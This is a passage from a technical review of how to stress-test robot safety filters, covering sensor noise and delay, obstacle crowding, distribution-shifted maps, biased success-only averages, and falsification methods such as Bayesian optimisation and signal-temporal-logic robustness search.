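The Real-World RL Suite has the widest choice of perturbations. It can freeze a sensor at its last value or drop its readings, repeat the controller's action for several steps, and change a physical parameter between episodes. In one mode the parameter drifts upwards and then jumps back, imitating a part that wears out and is replaced. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also ran the kind of test a filter needs, in which they trained a controller without perturbations and then changed one physical parameter at a time. In many cases the controller failed completely. The suite can also count constraint violations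 and make the limits stricter, but the controllers in that experiment ignored the constraints and had no filter.

Safe-control-gym's list omits delay, which is a serious gap. In the quadrotor example, the filter stops a drone whose mass matches the model with 4.6 cm to spare. At 3 m/s the drone covers that distance in 15 milliseconds, so a delay slightly longer than that between the filter's command and the motors' response causes a crash even when the modeled mass is exact. A sweep over mass alone would not reveal this failure.

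Safety-Gymnasium stresses a filter with complicated robots rather than injected disturbances. Ji and colleagues describe its environments in terms of robots, tasks and constraints, such as keeping out of hazardous areas, not touching fragile vases, avoiding moving objects and staying under a speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron's filter, which did well on the cart-pole, violated constraints on 37 per cent of steps with a two-legged walker and 83 per cent with the running robot HalfCheetah, even without perturbations. A simpler method, which only adds a penalty for violations during training, with an adaptive weight, violated them on 3 per cent of steps with the walker.

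Kushwaha and Biron used prediction errors to compute margins of 0.0009 for the cart-pole, 0.698 for the walker and 1.782 for HalfCheetah. They attribute the two large margins to the feet hitting the ground, which changes the velocity too abruptly for their linear model. With margins that large, the motors often can't satisfy the condition and the optimisation falls back on slack. Slack is a likelier explanation for both robots than their other argument, that the condition becomes trivial far outside the safe set because the required value of $h$ turns negative. The lowest $h$ they report for the walker is $-7.81$, and with their settings the condition then demands a predicted value of at least $0.1 \times (-7.81) + 0.698 \approx -0.08$. That would require almost complete recovery in a single step, which is close to impossible.

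With a stricter setting of the same filter, the walker's violation rate fell to 6.7 per cent, but the filter overrode 85 per cent of actions and the robot mostly stopped walking.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey first published in 2022, suggests that safe-control-gym may suit sim-to-real research better than Safety Gym because it offers randomisation and disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) applies perturbations to many more robots, includes a set of safety tasks, and recommends testing safe reinforcement-learning algorithms with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, 0.3. Testing at a single noise level makes algorithms easy to rank but doesn't show how much noise causes each one to fail.

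### Limits of simulated sweeps

The systems in safe-control-gym are deliberately simple. The 1D quadrotor has two state variables, the cart-pole four and the 2D quadrotor six. The project later added a 3D quadrotor, but nothing in the package makes contact with the ground the way a walking robot does. The margins above suggest how much ground contact matters. The learned model's error, measured in the direction that affects safety, was nearly 800 times larger on the walker than on the cart-pole. The cart-pole is therefore a useful first test for deciding whether a filter is worth testing further.

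Testers also choose the perturbations in advance and usually vary one at a time. In the quadrotor example, the drone stops in time if it is 3 per cent heavier than assumed, or if a low battery reduces motor thrust by 3 per cent. With both, the ratio of mass to thrust is $1.03/0.97 \approx 1.06$, past the breaking point of 1.048, and the drone hits the floor. Testing each perturbation separately at these levels would miss this failure. The time needed to test every combination grows quickly, though. Five perturbations at ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, and at 25 runs of five seconds each, the cart-pole simulation alone would take about six and a half days on one machine at the documented speed.

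The physics is also simulated, with some of the same simplifications as the filter. The filter's equation for the 1D quadrotor treats the drone as a rigid mass whose thrust responds instantly, and a simulator built on similar assumptions can't expose that error however much the tester changes the mass. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real-robot experiments are eventually necessary and chose simulation so that more researchers could take part. Dynamic Systems Lab, the Toronto group behind the simulator, lists a robot-learning competition at the 2022 IROS robotics conference that applied the same approach to real drones.

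## Stress tests that corrupt sensing or crowd the scene

A tester can also make the filter's task harder without changing the robot or its physics. One way is to corrupt the measurements the filter receives, as safe-control-gym's observation disturbances do. Another is to add obstacles or narrow the gaps between them. The filter's model of the robot can stay accurate in both cases, so these tests can expose failures that a sweep over mass or friction would miss.

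### How a wrong reading affects the robot

Take the slow wheeled robot again, with $\gamma = 0.2$, $c = 0.05$ and a controller that keeps pushing it towards the wall. Suppose the distance sensor is wrong by $n_t$, so the filter works with $h_t + n_t$. The filter then allows a step of $\gamma(h_t + n_t) - c$, and the true value afterwards is

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,h_t + c - \gamma\, n_t.$$

The filter multiplies the reading error by $\gamma$, so only a fifth of it counts at each step, while an error in the predicted motion counts in full. A constant reading error $n$ moves the resting point from $h = 0.25$ to $0.25 - n$, so the same margin that could not absorb a slide of 6 cm per step can absorb a sensor that always reads up to 25 cm too long.

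Delay is more dangerous. If the robot starts at rest 1.5 m from the wall, the filter allows 15 cm per step until readings from the approach arrive. Iterating the equation gives these results:

| Fault in the distance reading | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| New random error each step, standard deviation 10 cm | Hovers about 25 cm outside the limit, give or take 3 cm |
| Always 10 cm too long | Stops 15 cm outside the limit |
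| Always 30 cm too long | Stops 5 cm inside the forbidden zone |
| Three steps late | Comes within 9 cm of the limit, then backs off |
| Four steps late | Goes 5 cm into the forbidden zone, then backs off |
| Ten steps late | Hits the wall on the tenth step |

Random noise is easy to inject, but it is a mild test here because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. A filter that tolerates random noise may still fail when a sensor is miscalibrated or slow.

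### The SPARK humanoid filters

SPARK is an open-source benchmark for humanoid robot safety. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, introduced it with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid that must reach targets with its hands, and in some tasks walk to a goal, among floating spheres. Each pair of a body part and an obstacle gets a safety index, which is positive when the two are too close. This is the opposite sign to $h$. Five filters use these indices in different ways:

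- The control barrier function filter (CBF) limits how fast every index may rise, even while the robot is safe.
- The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) acts only on indices that have reached zero, and makes them fall at a fixed rate.
- The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm (SSS) also waits until an index reaches zero, but then uses the CBF's rule.
- The Potential Field Method (PFM) pushes the point of the robot closest to an obstacle away from it.
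- The Sliding Mode Algorithm (SMA) corrects only the single worst index.

CBF, SSA and SSS solve an optimisation problem with many constraints, so crowding can leave them without a solution. PFM and SMA always return an action, but avoiding one sphere may push the robot into another.

Sun and colleagues compared scenes with 10 and 50 obstacles. When the robot had to walk and reach among fixed obstacles, CBF's success rate fell from 100 to 93 per cent with the larger number, and SMA's fell from 97 to 63 per cent. With the robot's base fixed and 50 moving obstacles, SMA succeeded in 95 per cent of scenes and CBF in 48 per cent. Sun and colleagues describe 50 test scenes, but a success rate such as 0.9667 can't come from 50 runs. All their published success rates are consistent with 60 runs.

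These comparisons understate the effect of crowding because Sun and colleagues retuned every filter for every task. For the walking robot among moving obstacles, they set CBF's gain to 3 with 10 obstacles and to 100 with 50. A user who tuned the filter in an uncrowded room and then took the robot into a crowded one would not have the second setting. The results therefore show how well each filter can handle a crowd only after it has been tuned for one.

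Sun and colleagues named stress testing as future work. Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, took up one SPARK case, in which the G1 has a whole-body goal among fixed obstacles. Their test has four steps:

1. They run the case without any attack, for 5,000 steps with each of three random seeds.
2. They replace the function that computes robot-obstacle distances, so that the filter receives corrupted values while the simulated world stays the same. One attack adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10. The other returns distances that are up to 10 steps old. These runs last 2,000 steps.
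3. In a separate test, they leave the distances alone and place 5, 15 or 30 obstacles in the scene.
4. They find the smallest robot-obstacle distance at each step and count the steps on which it is negative, which they call collision steps. They also measure how far the hands are from their goals.

The crowding test gave these counts of collision steps:

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
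|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Which filter is safest depends on the number of obstacles. With 5 obstacles, four filters tie at zero. CBF is clearly best with 15, and SMA is slightly ahead of it with 30. PFM looks as safe as any other filter with 5 obstacles but has more than six times SMA's count with 30.

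Three of the counts fall when the number of obstacles doubles from 15 to 30. More obstacles should not make a scene safer, so the spheres' positions probably matter as much as their number, and testing only a few layouts can't separate the two effects. A count of collision steps, like the share of time in violation that Yuan and colleagues plotted, doesn't show how many separate violations occurred, so SSA's 166 steps with 5 obstacles could come from a single violation.

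Noise and delay changed the filters' ranking again. Under noise, PFM's collision steps and goal error rose sharply, while CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. Under delay, the filters' results were closer together. PFM had the fewest collision steps, and SSA had the most at the longest delay. Ghosh and colleagues report these results in graphs and descriptions, without a table of values, and call them preliminary. The obstacles were fixed, so delayed distance readings were wrong only because the robot had moved. The same delay would be more dangerous if people were walking towards the robot.

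In a crowded scene, adding noise to many distances at once can also make the filter react to contacts that are not about to happen. SPARK's published configuration checks 19 parts of the robot against every obstacle, which makes 190 distances with 10 obstacles. If each distance gets its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, at any moment one of them will typically be about 0.27 too short. Noise tests therefore need to count needless interventions as well as collisions. They also need to score runs with the true distances. Ghosh and colleagues state that the simulated world was unchanged, but do not say whether the distances in their logs bypassed the corrupted function.

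The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. It tested mainly one benchmark case with few seeds, because a full run often took several hours per seed. Some runs repeatedly printed "No Solution", a sign of infeasibility, but the paper does not report how often. Without that count, a reader can't tell whether a filter chose a bad action or had no acceptable action to choose. The paper does not directly compare its baseline with the original SPARK results, and it has not been peer reviewed. The methods section names two filter variants, RSSA and RSSS, that are missing from the crowding table, and omits SSS, which is in the table.

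All the SPARK filters in this study use given models. The G1 model is simplified and assumes the robot reaches any commanded velocity at once. The study therefore demonstrates a testing method but is not direct evidence about filters with learned models. The method would transfer easily, since a tester can corrupt a learned filter's input in the same way.

### Filters with learned parts

A few recent studies have applied similar tests to filters that do contain learned parts. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) starts from two existing ways to handle an uncertain position. A point-based filter checks the estimated position and adds a margin, but it tends to allow collisions as the error grows. A set-based filter looks for one action that is safe for every position the robot might be in.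 It becomes overly cautious when the robot could be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, because no steering direction is safe for both positions.

Rober and colleagues train a network to choose the margin. The network first imitates a worst-case calculation, then improves through simulated runs in which the estimated position differs from the true one by a constant random offset. This fault is harder to handle than noise redrawn at each step, for the reasons in the wheeled-robot example. The filter avoided collisions in simulations of a 12-variable quadrotor, and it got a real robot dog through an obstacle field with position errors that made a standard CBF collide. The network has no formal guarantee, and it needs a bound on the sensing error as an input. A stress test should also include errors larger than that bound, since a failing sensor can exceed it.

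*V-OCBF* (2025) tests learned barrier functions for a ground vehicle by adding noise of up to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the possible control action. Over 500 trials at each level, with five random seeds, it reports only a mild drop in the share of trials that stay in the safe set. The number of trials and the graded noise levels are strengths. The paper presents the result as evidence that the filter tolerates an inaccurate dynamics model, but action noise is a poor substitute for model error. A wrong model tends to err in the same direction at every step, while noise that changes randomly from step to step mostly cancels out.

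Crowding can also remove a learned filter's advantage. *ORN-CBF* (2025) introduces a filter in which a network produces the barrier function from the robot's local view of nearby obstacles. In a later evaluation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the ORN-CBF filter had a higher success rate than a comparison method with up to 20 obstacles but the same rate with 30, so a test that stopped at 20 would have missed the loss of its advantage. The filter's guarantee assumes static obstacles, an accurate model and full knowledge of the state. On a real ground robot, model mismatch and measurement noise sometimes pushed the barrier value slightly below zero. A small buffer zone prevented collisions, so a collision count alone would have missed these breaches.

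Latent safety filters take camera images as input, so faults can also be injected there, but in *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) instead changed the motion of a simulated car.

### Shifted maps in SAFTER

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tests a different combination, a learned nominal controller with a filter that uses a given motion model. A neural network steers a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using laser scanner readings. The filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without hitting any scanned point. It checks each of 120 laser rays at 20 moments over the next four seconds, then merges these 2,400 conditions with its others into one constraint that it can solve with a formula. The filter is active during training, so the network learns to work with it.

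Training uses five maps with round obstacles of one size. The test maps then move away from them in stages. The Low-Shift map has more obstacles and swaps the start and goal areas, Medium-Shift narrows the passages, and High-Shift adds new obstacle sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. Each method ran 500 episodes per map, and an episode failed if the robot hit something or fell. The success rates, in per cent, were:

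| Method | Low-Shift | Medium-Shift | High-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| Same braking check, solved by an optimiser | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| CBF filter that checks only the current state | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| SEA-Nav, an earlier learned navigation method | 93.8 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| CBF-RL, an earlier method trained with a filter | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without a filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |

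In Cinun and Hu's table, the optimiser version beats SAFTER on Low-Shift, by a tiny margin, and on High-Shift, although they write that SAFTER outperformed the baselines on all three maps. The table better supports the broader finding that both methods with the braking check did much better than the filter without it. Testing at three levels also revealed the collapse of SEA-Nav, which would have looked strong in a single mild test. On two real-world maps, with 30 trials on each, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3 and 76.7 per cent of trials.

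It's hard to tell how much of SAFTER's robustness comes from the filter at run time. On the training maps, the controller succeeded in 95.1 per cent of episodes with the filter off and 99.7 per cent with it on. Cinun and Hu did not report this comparison for the shifted maps, where it would have been most informative.

Reporting failures and timeouts separately also helps show whether a drop in success reflects a loss of safety. During training, SAFTER penalises the network whenever the filter has to correct it. Removing this penalty lowered success on Low-Shift from 98.8 to 95.6 per cent because more robots ran out of time, while failures fell from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent. On High-Shift, failures fell from 38.6 to 20.6 per cent. A designer who cared most about collisions would choose the version without the penalty on all three maps.

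The three maps vary only obstacles and routes, although the filter depends entirely on its laser scan. Cinun and Hu state that their guarantee does not cover arbitrary scanner noise, hidden obstacles or moving obstacles missing from the model. The kind of corruption that Ghosh and colleagues injected would be a natural next test.

### Averages over successful runs

Cinun and Hu also report path length and travel time, averaged over successful episodes only, and warn readers to interpret both together with the success rates. To see why, suppose two methods each attempt 50 open routes and 50 narrow ones.

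| | Open routes | Narrow routes | Average time over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | All succeed, 20 s each | All succeed, 40 s each | 30 s |
| Method B | All succeed, 22 s each | All crash | 22 s |

Method B crashes on half of the routes and is slower on every route it completes, yet its average time is 8 seconds shorter. The crashes improve its score by removing the slow routes from the average. Path length has the same problem, and so does any measure of comfort or smoothness that leaves out failed runs. Glossop's reward per time step had a similar flaw.

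The SAFTER results contain a real case. On Medium-Shift, SEA-Nav's successful runs took 14.2 seconds on average, compared with 28.1 seconds for SAFTER, but SEA-Nav failed in almost half of its episodes. Selection does not explain the whole gap, because SEA-Nav was also about twice as fast on Low-Shift, where it succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time. It probably is a faster method. But the Medium-Shift average leaves out the price of that speed. If every failed episode counted as $T$ seconds, the two methods would tie when

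$$0.506 \times 14.21 + 0.494\,T = 0.886 \times 28.10 + 0.114\,T, \quad \text{so} \quad T \approx 47 \text{ s}.$$

SAFTER scores better than SEA-Nav only if each failure counts as more than 47 seconds. No number of seconds really captures the harm of hitting a person, so this kind of combined score depends on a choice that the tester must state. SEA-Nav had no successful runs on High-Shift and therefore no average, though a single lucky success would have given it one.

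Comparing times only on routes that both methods completed avoids the distortion. In the invented example, this gives 20 seconds for A and 22 for B, which is the correct order. It requires running both methods on the same routes and recording the result for each route. Sun and colleagues did part of this for SPARK by reporting the share of scenes solved by one filter that another filter also solved. With the robot's base fixed and 50 moving obstacles, SSA solved 95 per cent of the scenes that CBF solved, while CBF solved 53 per cent of those that SSA solved. Times on shared routes still leave out the hardest routes, so they should be reported with the success rate.

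## Falsification: searching for the conditions that break a filter

In falsification, a program chooses the test conditions, so the tester does not have to vary them one at a time or run every combination. The tester supplies a simulator, a filter with its nominal controller, a range for each condition that may vary, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the robot must do or avoid. The program runs the simulator, scores the run, and uses the score to pick the next conditions. A run that breaks the specification is a counterexample.

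Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, write the problem as a minimisation. Let $e$ be one choice of conditions, such as a mass and a starting speed, from the allowed set $\mathcal E$, and let $\rho(e)$ be the robustness value of the resulting run. The program looks for

$$e^* = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal E}\ \rho(e)$$

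and has a counterexample as soon as any $\rho(e)$ is negative. It needs no equations for the robot or the filter, only a way to run them, so it can test a filter built around a neural network in the same way as one built around a formula.

### The robustness value

Testers usually write the specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, give the standard rules for turning such a statement into a number:

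| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| The distance is above $d$ at one moment | Distance minus $d$ |
| Always A | The smallest value of A during the run |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A during the run |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |

For "always keep the distance above $d$", the value is therefore

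$$\rho = \min_t\,(\text{distance}_t - d).$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, and its distances at six moments are 1.50, 1.10, 0.80, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.58 m. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.00, 0.60, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.08, so the robustness value, the smallest of these, is 0.05 m. If the fifth distance had been 0.47 m, the value would be −0.03 m and the run would be a counterexample. A pass-or-fail result would not show how close the first run came to failing, and that information guides the search. But the value depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that spends one step 3 cm inside the forbidden zone scores the same as one that stays there for ten seconds.

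The same rules can describe a filter that keeps the robot safe but stops it from reaching its goal. If the specification also requires the robot to come within 0.2 m of its goal at some point, and the robot never gets closer than 1.2 m, that requirement has a value of −1.0. The whole specification then has the value $\min(0.05, -1.0) = -1.0$, and the search will look for conditions in which the filter freezes the robot.

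A specification for finding needless interventions could be "if the unfiltered run is safe, the filter never changes the speed by more than 0.1 m/s". "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the specification's value is the larger of the values for "not A" and "B". If the unfiltered robot stays 0.3 m clear of the limit and the filter changes its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the value is $\max(-0.3,\ 0.1 - 0.25) = -0.15$, which is a counterexample because it is negative. Each set of conditions requires two simulated runs, one with the filter and one without.

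That calculation compares metres with metres per second. Kötz and colleagues mention this "scale problem" and a tool, ForeSee, that works around it. If a specification combines a distance limit with a tilt limit, a margin of 0.05 m always counts as smaller than a margin of 2 degrees, so the search ignores the tilt until the robot has almost reached its tilt limit. Dividing each margin by its limit is a simple remedy. Infeasibility is harder to score because the solver either finds an action or doesn't. If the filter has a slack variable, the search can use the amount of slack as a graded score.

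### One search, step by step

The descending drone from the mass example makes a convenient test case. Its filter applies full thrust at 1.1 times the stopping distance it expects, and the drone's true mass is $r$ times the assumed one. If the specification is that the height always stays above zero, the robustness value is

$$\rho(v,r) = \frac{v^2}{2g}\left(1.1 - \frac{r}{2-r}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed of descent. The simulator has to let the drone pass through the floor. Otherwise the height would stop at zero and the value could never become negative.

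A search by Bayesian optimisation, which is the method Shahrooei and colleagues use, might go like this:

1. The tester allows speeds from 0.5 to 3 m/s and masses from 0.9 to 1.1 times the assumed one, with a budget of 30 runs.
2. The program starts with a few random conditions. A drone at 1 m/s with $r = 0.95$ scores 1.0 cm, one at 2 m/s with $r = 1.02$ scores 1.2 cm, and one at 2.5 m/s with $r = 0.92$ scores 7.9 cm.
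3. It fits a Gaussian process to these results, which predicts a value for every untested condition and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
4. It chooses the next run by weighing low predictions against high uncertainty. Here it might pick a fast, heavy drone, at 3 m/s with $r = 1.06$.
5. That run scores −1.3 cm, so it is a counterexample.
6. The program adds the result to its data and returns to step 3 until it has used its budget. The lowest value within these ranges is −5.6 cm, at 3 m/s with $r = 1.1$.

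Shahrooei and colleagues base step 4 on entropy search. The program keeps a probability distribution $P_n(e^*)$ over where the lowest value might lie after $n$ runs. It then scores each candidate $e$ by the expected drop in that distribution's entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty:

$$\alpha(e) = H\big(P_n(e^*)\big) - \mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(P_n(e^* \mid \rho(e))\big)\Big].$$

The program gives a low score to any run whose result it can already predict, because that run would add little information. Some searches stop at the first counterexample, while others continue looking for more or worse failures.

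### How the value can mislead the search

The search in the example works because it varies mass as well as speed. The table gives the robustness value, in centimetres, for three masses.

| True mass ÷ assumed mass | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.10 | −0.16 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −5.6 |

Suppose a tester fixes the drone's mass at 3 per cent above the assumed mass and searches over speed alone. The value shrinks towards zero as the drone slows down, so the search concentrates on the slowest descents. These look like near misses, but they are the least dangerous runs in the range and none of them fails. With a 10 per cent error, every speed fails and the fastest descent gives the lowest value. The search must vary the mass because the sign of the value depends only on the mass. Dividing the value by $v^2/2g$,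 the stopping distance the filter predicts, removes the speed and leaves $1.1 - r/(2-r)$.

Varying the mass creates a different problem, because the search ends at the heaviest drone the tester allowed. The same filter's worst result is −5.6 cm with masses up to 1.1 times the assumed one and −35 cm with masses up to 1.3 times. To find the breaking point, at 1.048 times the assumed mass, the program would have to search for the smallest change in mass that makes the result negative.

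The value that guides the search can also stay nearly constant when the filter works. If the model is right, the slow wheeled robot always comes to rest 25 cm outside its limit, so a search over its starting position would get nearly the same value every time. It would be better to vary a condition that the filter's model gets wrong, such as how far the floor makes the robot slide at each step, because the value falls steadily as the slide grows.

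The tester could also search for failures of the guarantee itself, using the specification that the barrier loss never exceeds the margin $c$. This search exposes a false assumption early, but most of the counterexamples will be harmless when they happen, like the wheeled robot's 15 cm slide far from the wall.

### What the tools search over

| Tool | What varies | How it chooses the next run |
|---|---|---|
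| S-TaLiRo, Breach | Input signals over time | Minimises the robustness value |
| VerifAI with Scenic | Scenes that the tester describes | Samples scenes, with or without guidance from earlier scores |
| Adaptive stress testing | A disturbance at every time step | Reinforcement learning that rewards likely failures |
| Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation | Fixed parameters such as mass, and the choice of simulator | Expected information per unit of cost |

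S-TaLiRo and Breach are toolboxes for MATLAB, the engineering software in which many control systems are designed. S-TaLiRo has a Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo. These tools suit conditions that change during a run, such as wind or a moving target. Each condition can take a different value at every instant, so the tools represent it with a few control points and interpolate between them. A 40-second gust with one control point every five seconds becomes a search over eight numbers. That search can't find a failure that requires the wind to reverse every second.

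Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes, and VerifAI is a toolkit that can sample scenes from these descriptions, simulate them and score them. A tester could specify in Scenic that a person stands one to three metres from the robot, partly hidden by a shelf. This suits tests of a filter in crowded rooms, because the description can rule out people standing inside walls.

Adaptive stress testing treats the environment as an opponent that picks a disturbance at each step. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) says it uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Suppose random pushes are independent and normally distributed. Ten pushes of one standard deviation in the same direction add up to one push of ten standard deviations. Relative to no push at all, the log-likelihood of the ten small pushes is $-10 \times \tfrac12 = -5$, and that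 of the single large one is $-\tfrac12 \times 10^2 = -50$. If both cause a crash, the method strongly favours the small pushes, while a search that only minimises the robustness value favours neither. Kim notes that the method focuses on sequences in time and not on fixed parameters, so it suits noise or wind better than a wrong mass.

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation adds the choice of simulator to every step of the search. Shahrooei and colleagues model the result of the expensive simulator as a scaled copy of the cheap one's result plus a gap:

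$$\rho_{\text{high}}(e) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{low}}(e) + \rho_{\text{gap}}(e).$$

The program learns the scale $\eta$ and the gap from runs in both simulators. It then picks the conditions and the simulator with the highest $\alpha$ divided by cost.

They tried this on three small tasks with reinforcement-learning controllers: a cart-pole, a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, and a lunar lander. Their low-fidelity simulator was the high-fidelity one with either noise added to its states or the states rounded to two decimals. They counted each high-fidelity run as 5 units of computation and each low-fidelity run as 1. They compared the method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and with random search. The lowest values in the table are averages over ten experiments.

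| | Cart-pole | Hill-climbing car | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive runs saved, noisy cheap simulator | Up to 20% | 24% | 23% |
| Expensive runs saved, rounded cheap simulator | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Lowest value, noisy cheap simulator | −0.102 | −0.054 | −0.362 |
| Lowest value, rounded cheap simulator | −0.102 | −0.054 | −0.492 |
| Lowest value, ordinary Bayesian optimisation | −0.099 | −0.051 | −0.551 |
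| Lowest value, random search | −0.098 | −0.042 | −0.291 |

The savings are modest. Replacing 24 per cent of the computationally heavy runs with lighter ones cuts total computation by 19 per cent, assuming a heavy run takes five times as much computation as a light one. On the lunar lander, however, ordinary Bayesian optimisation found more severe failures than either version of the new method.

The failures were also easy to find. Random search did almost as well as the other methods on the cart-pole, where the range for the force on the cart includes zero, and no controller can hold up the pole without force. The lander had to stay within 0.1 of the centre line, but the search could shift it sideways by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the shift applies at the start, as seems likely, four-fifths of that range violates the specification before the controller acts. Shahrooei and colleagues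 did not test a safety filter, but with ranges like these a filter would fail too, however good its model.

### Searching a learned copy of the robot

Kötz and colleagues reduce the number of runs much further by learning the behaviour of the whole system and searching the learned copy. Their program works in a loop:

1. Run the real system once with a random input and record what it does.
2. Train a neural network to reproduce the recorded motion, then fit a compact formula to the network.
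3. Use an optimiser to find the input that gives the lowest robustness value according to the formula.
4. Try that input on the real system. If it breaks the specification, stop.
5. If it doesn't, the counterexample was spurious. Add the new recording to the data and return to step 2.

Step 4 matters because an optimiser will exploit any error in the formula. In the only example where Kötz and colleagues report both values, the formula predicted −2.13 and the system gave −2.014. Their "real" system was a simulation in which a neural-network controller holds a magnet above a coil.

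They compared their method with results from ARCH-COMP 2024, a yearly competition whose falsification category tests tools on shared problems. Two of the three specifications require the magnet to settle to within about 3 or 4 per cent of its target within two seconds. The third sets out how it must settle during the first three seconds. Each tool made ten attempts to falsify each specification. The table shows how many attempts found a counterexample, with the average number of runs in brackets.

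| Method | Shape of the input signal | 3% tolerance | 4% tolerance | Detailed settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kötz and colleagues | Free | 10 (3.0) | 10 (2.4) | 6 (4.8) |
| FReaK | Competitor's choice | 10 (2.0) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (192.3) |
| FReaK | Set by the rules | 10 (37.2) | 10 (534.0) | 10 (165.3) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Competitor's choice | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Set by the rules | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
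| Uniform random sampling | Competitor's choice | 10 (38.6) | No data | No data |
| Uniform random sampling | Set by the rules | 10 (277.2) | No data | 8 (457.1) |

Guided search doesn't always find failures in fewer runs than random sampling. On the first specification, Ψ-TaLiRo needed nearly ten times as many runs as random sampling when competitors chose the input's shape, but less than a third as many when the competition rules fixed it. A falsifier's results are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states how the inputs could vary.

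The averages in brackets cover only successful attempts, so they have the same selection problem as travel times averaged over successful runs. On the third specification, six successes averaging 4.8 runs and four failures that each used all 10 allowed runs come to 69 runs, or about 11.5 per counterexample. That is still far fewer than the other tools needed. Kötz and colleagues also discarded "fluke" counterexamples, in which the input broke the real system but the optimiser had not converged. This makes sense when comparing methods, but a tester checking a filter should keep every real failure, however the program found it.

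Few benchmarks in the competition resemble a learned safety filter. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which tries a general-purpose language model as the search program, lists the 2025 problems. They include an automatic transmission, the magnet, a line of cars following each other, a steam condenser, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter's system for avoiding collisions with the ground. The F-16 system comes closest because it is designed to prevent crashes, but engineers wrote its rules by hand. Each tool gets ten independent attempts per specification, of up to 1,500 simulations each. The *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (July 2026) cover the two latest editions.

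### Mapping the edge of failure in ROBOGATE

Kim's ROBOGATE maps where failures begin rather than searching for the worst one, which is closer to what was needed in the quadrotor example. It is a single-author preprint from a company that develops the software. The main experiments tested a scripted pick-and-place controller without a safety filter.

In the first stage, Kim ran 10,000 simulations with each of two robot arms, a Franka Panda and a UR5e, sampling each condition evenly across a range of values. The Franka runs varied eight conditions, including friction from 0.05 to 1.2, object mass from 0.05 to 2 kg, and up to five obstacles. The second stage added 10,000 Franka runs in the ranges where between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier runs had succeeded. The Franka's success rate was 33.3 per cent in the first stage and 63.9 per cent in the second. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours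 on one workstation.

Kim then fitted a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which half the attempts succeed with an object of mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

A user can apply a formula like this directly to the objects they plan to handle. For 0.1 kg it gives a required friction of 0.43, as Kim states. For 1 kg Kim states 0.62, but the formula gives $1.888/2.291 \approx 0.82$, so at least one of the two is wrong. Above about 1.4 kg the required friction exceeds 1.2, the highest value tested, so the formula is an extrapolation.

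It is also unclear how much the second stage helped. Kim scores how well a model tells successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.754 to 0.780 with the second-stage data. In a comparison meant to hold the budget at 20,000 runs, Kim reports 0.754 for even sampling, the same score as for the first stage alone with 10,000. The gain may come from doubling the data rather than choosing it better.

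### Searching for errors in the safety function

All the searches so far look for a run that goes wrong. A second kind of search needs no runs and checks the learned safety function directly for any state where the function breaks its own defining condition.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, built an influential version. They learned Lyapunov functions, which prove that a robot returns to a resting point, whereas a barrier function proves that it stays in the safe set. A Lyapunov function $V$ must be positive everywhere except at the resting point and must fall as the robot moves. Chang and colleagues train a network for $V$ together with a controller, then give a solver the opposite statement:

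$$\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2 \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \big(V(x) \le 0 \ \text{ or }\ \dot V(x) \ge 0\big).$$

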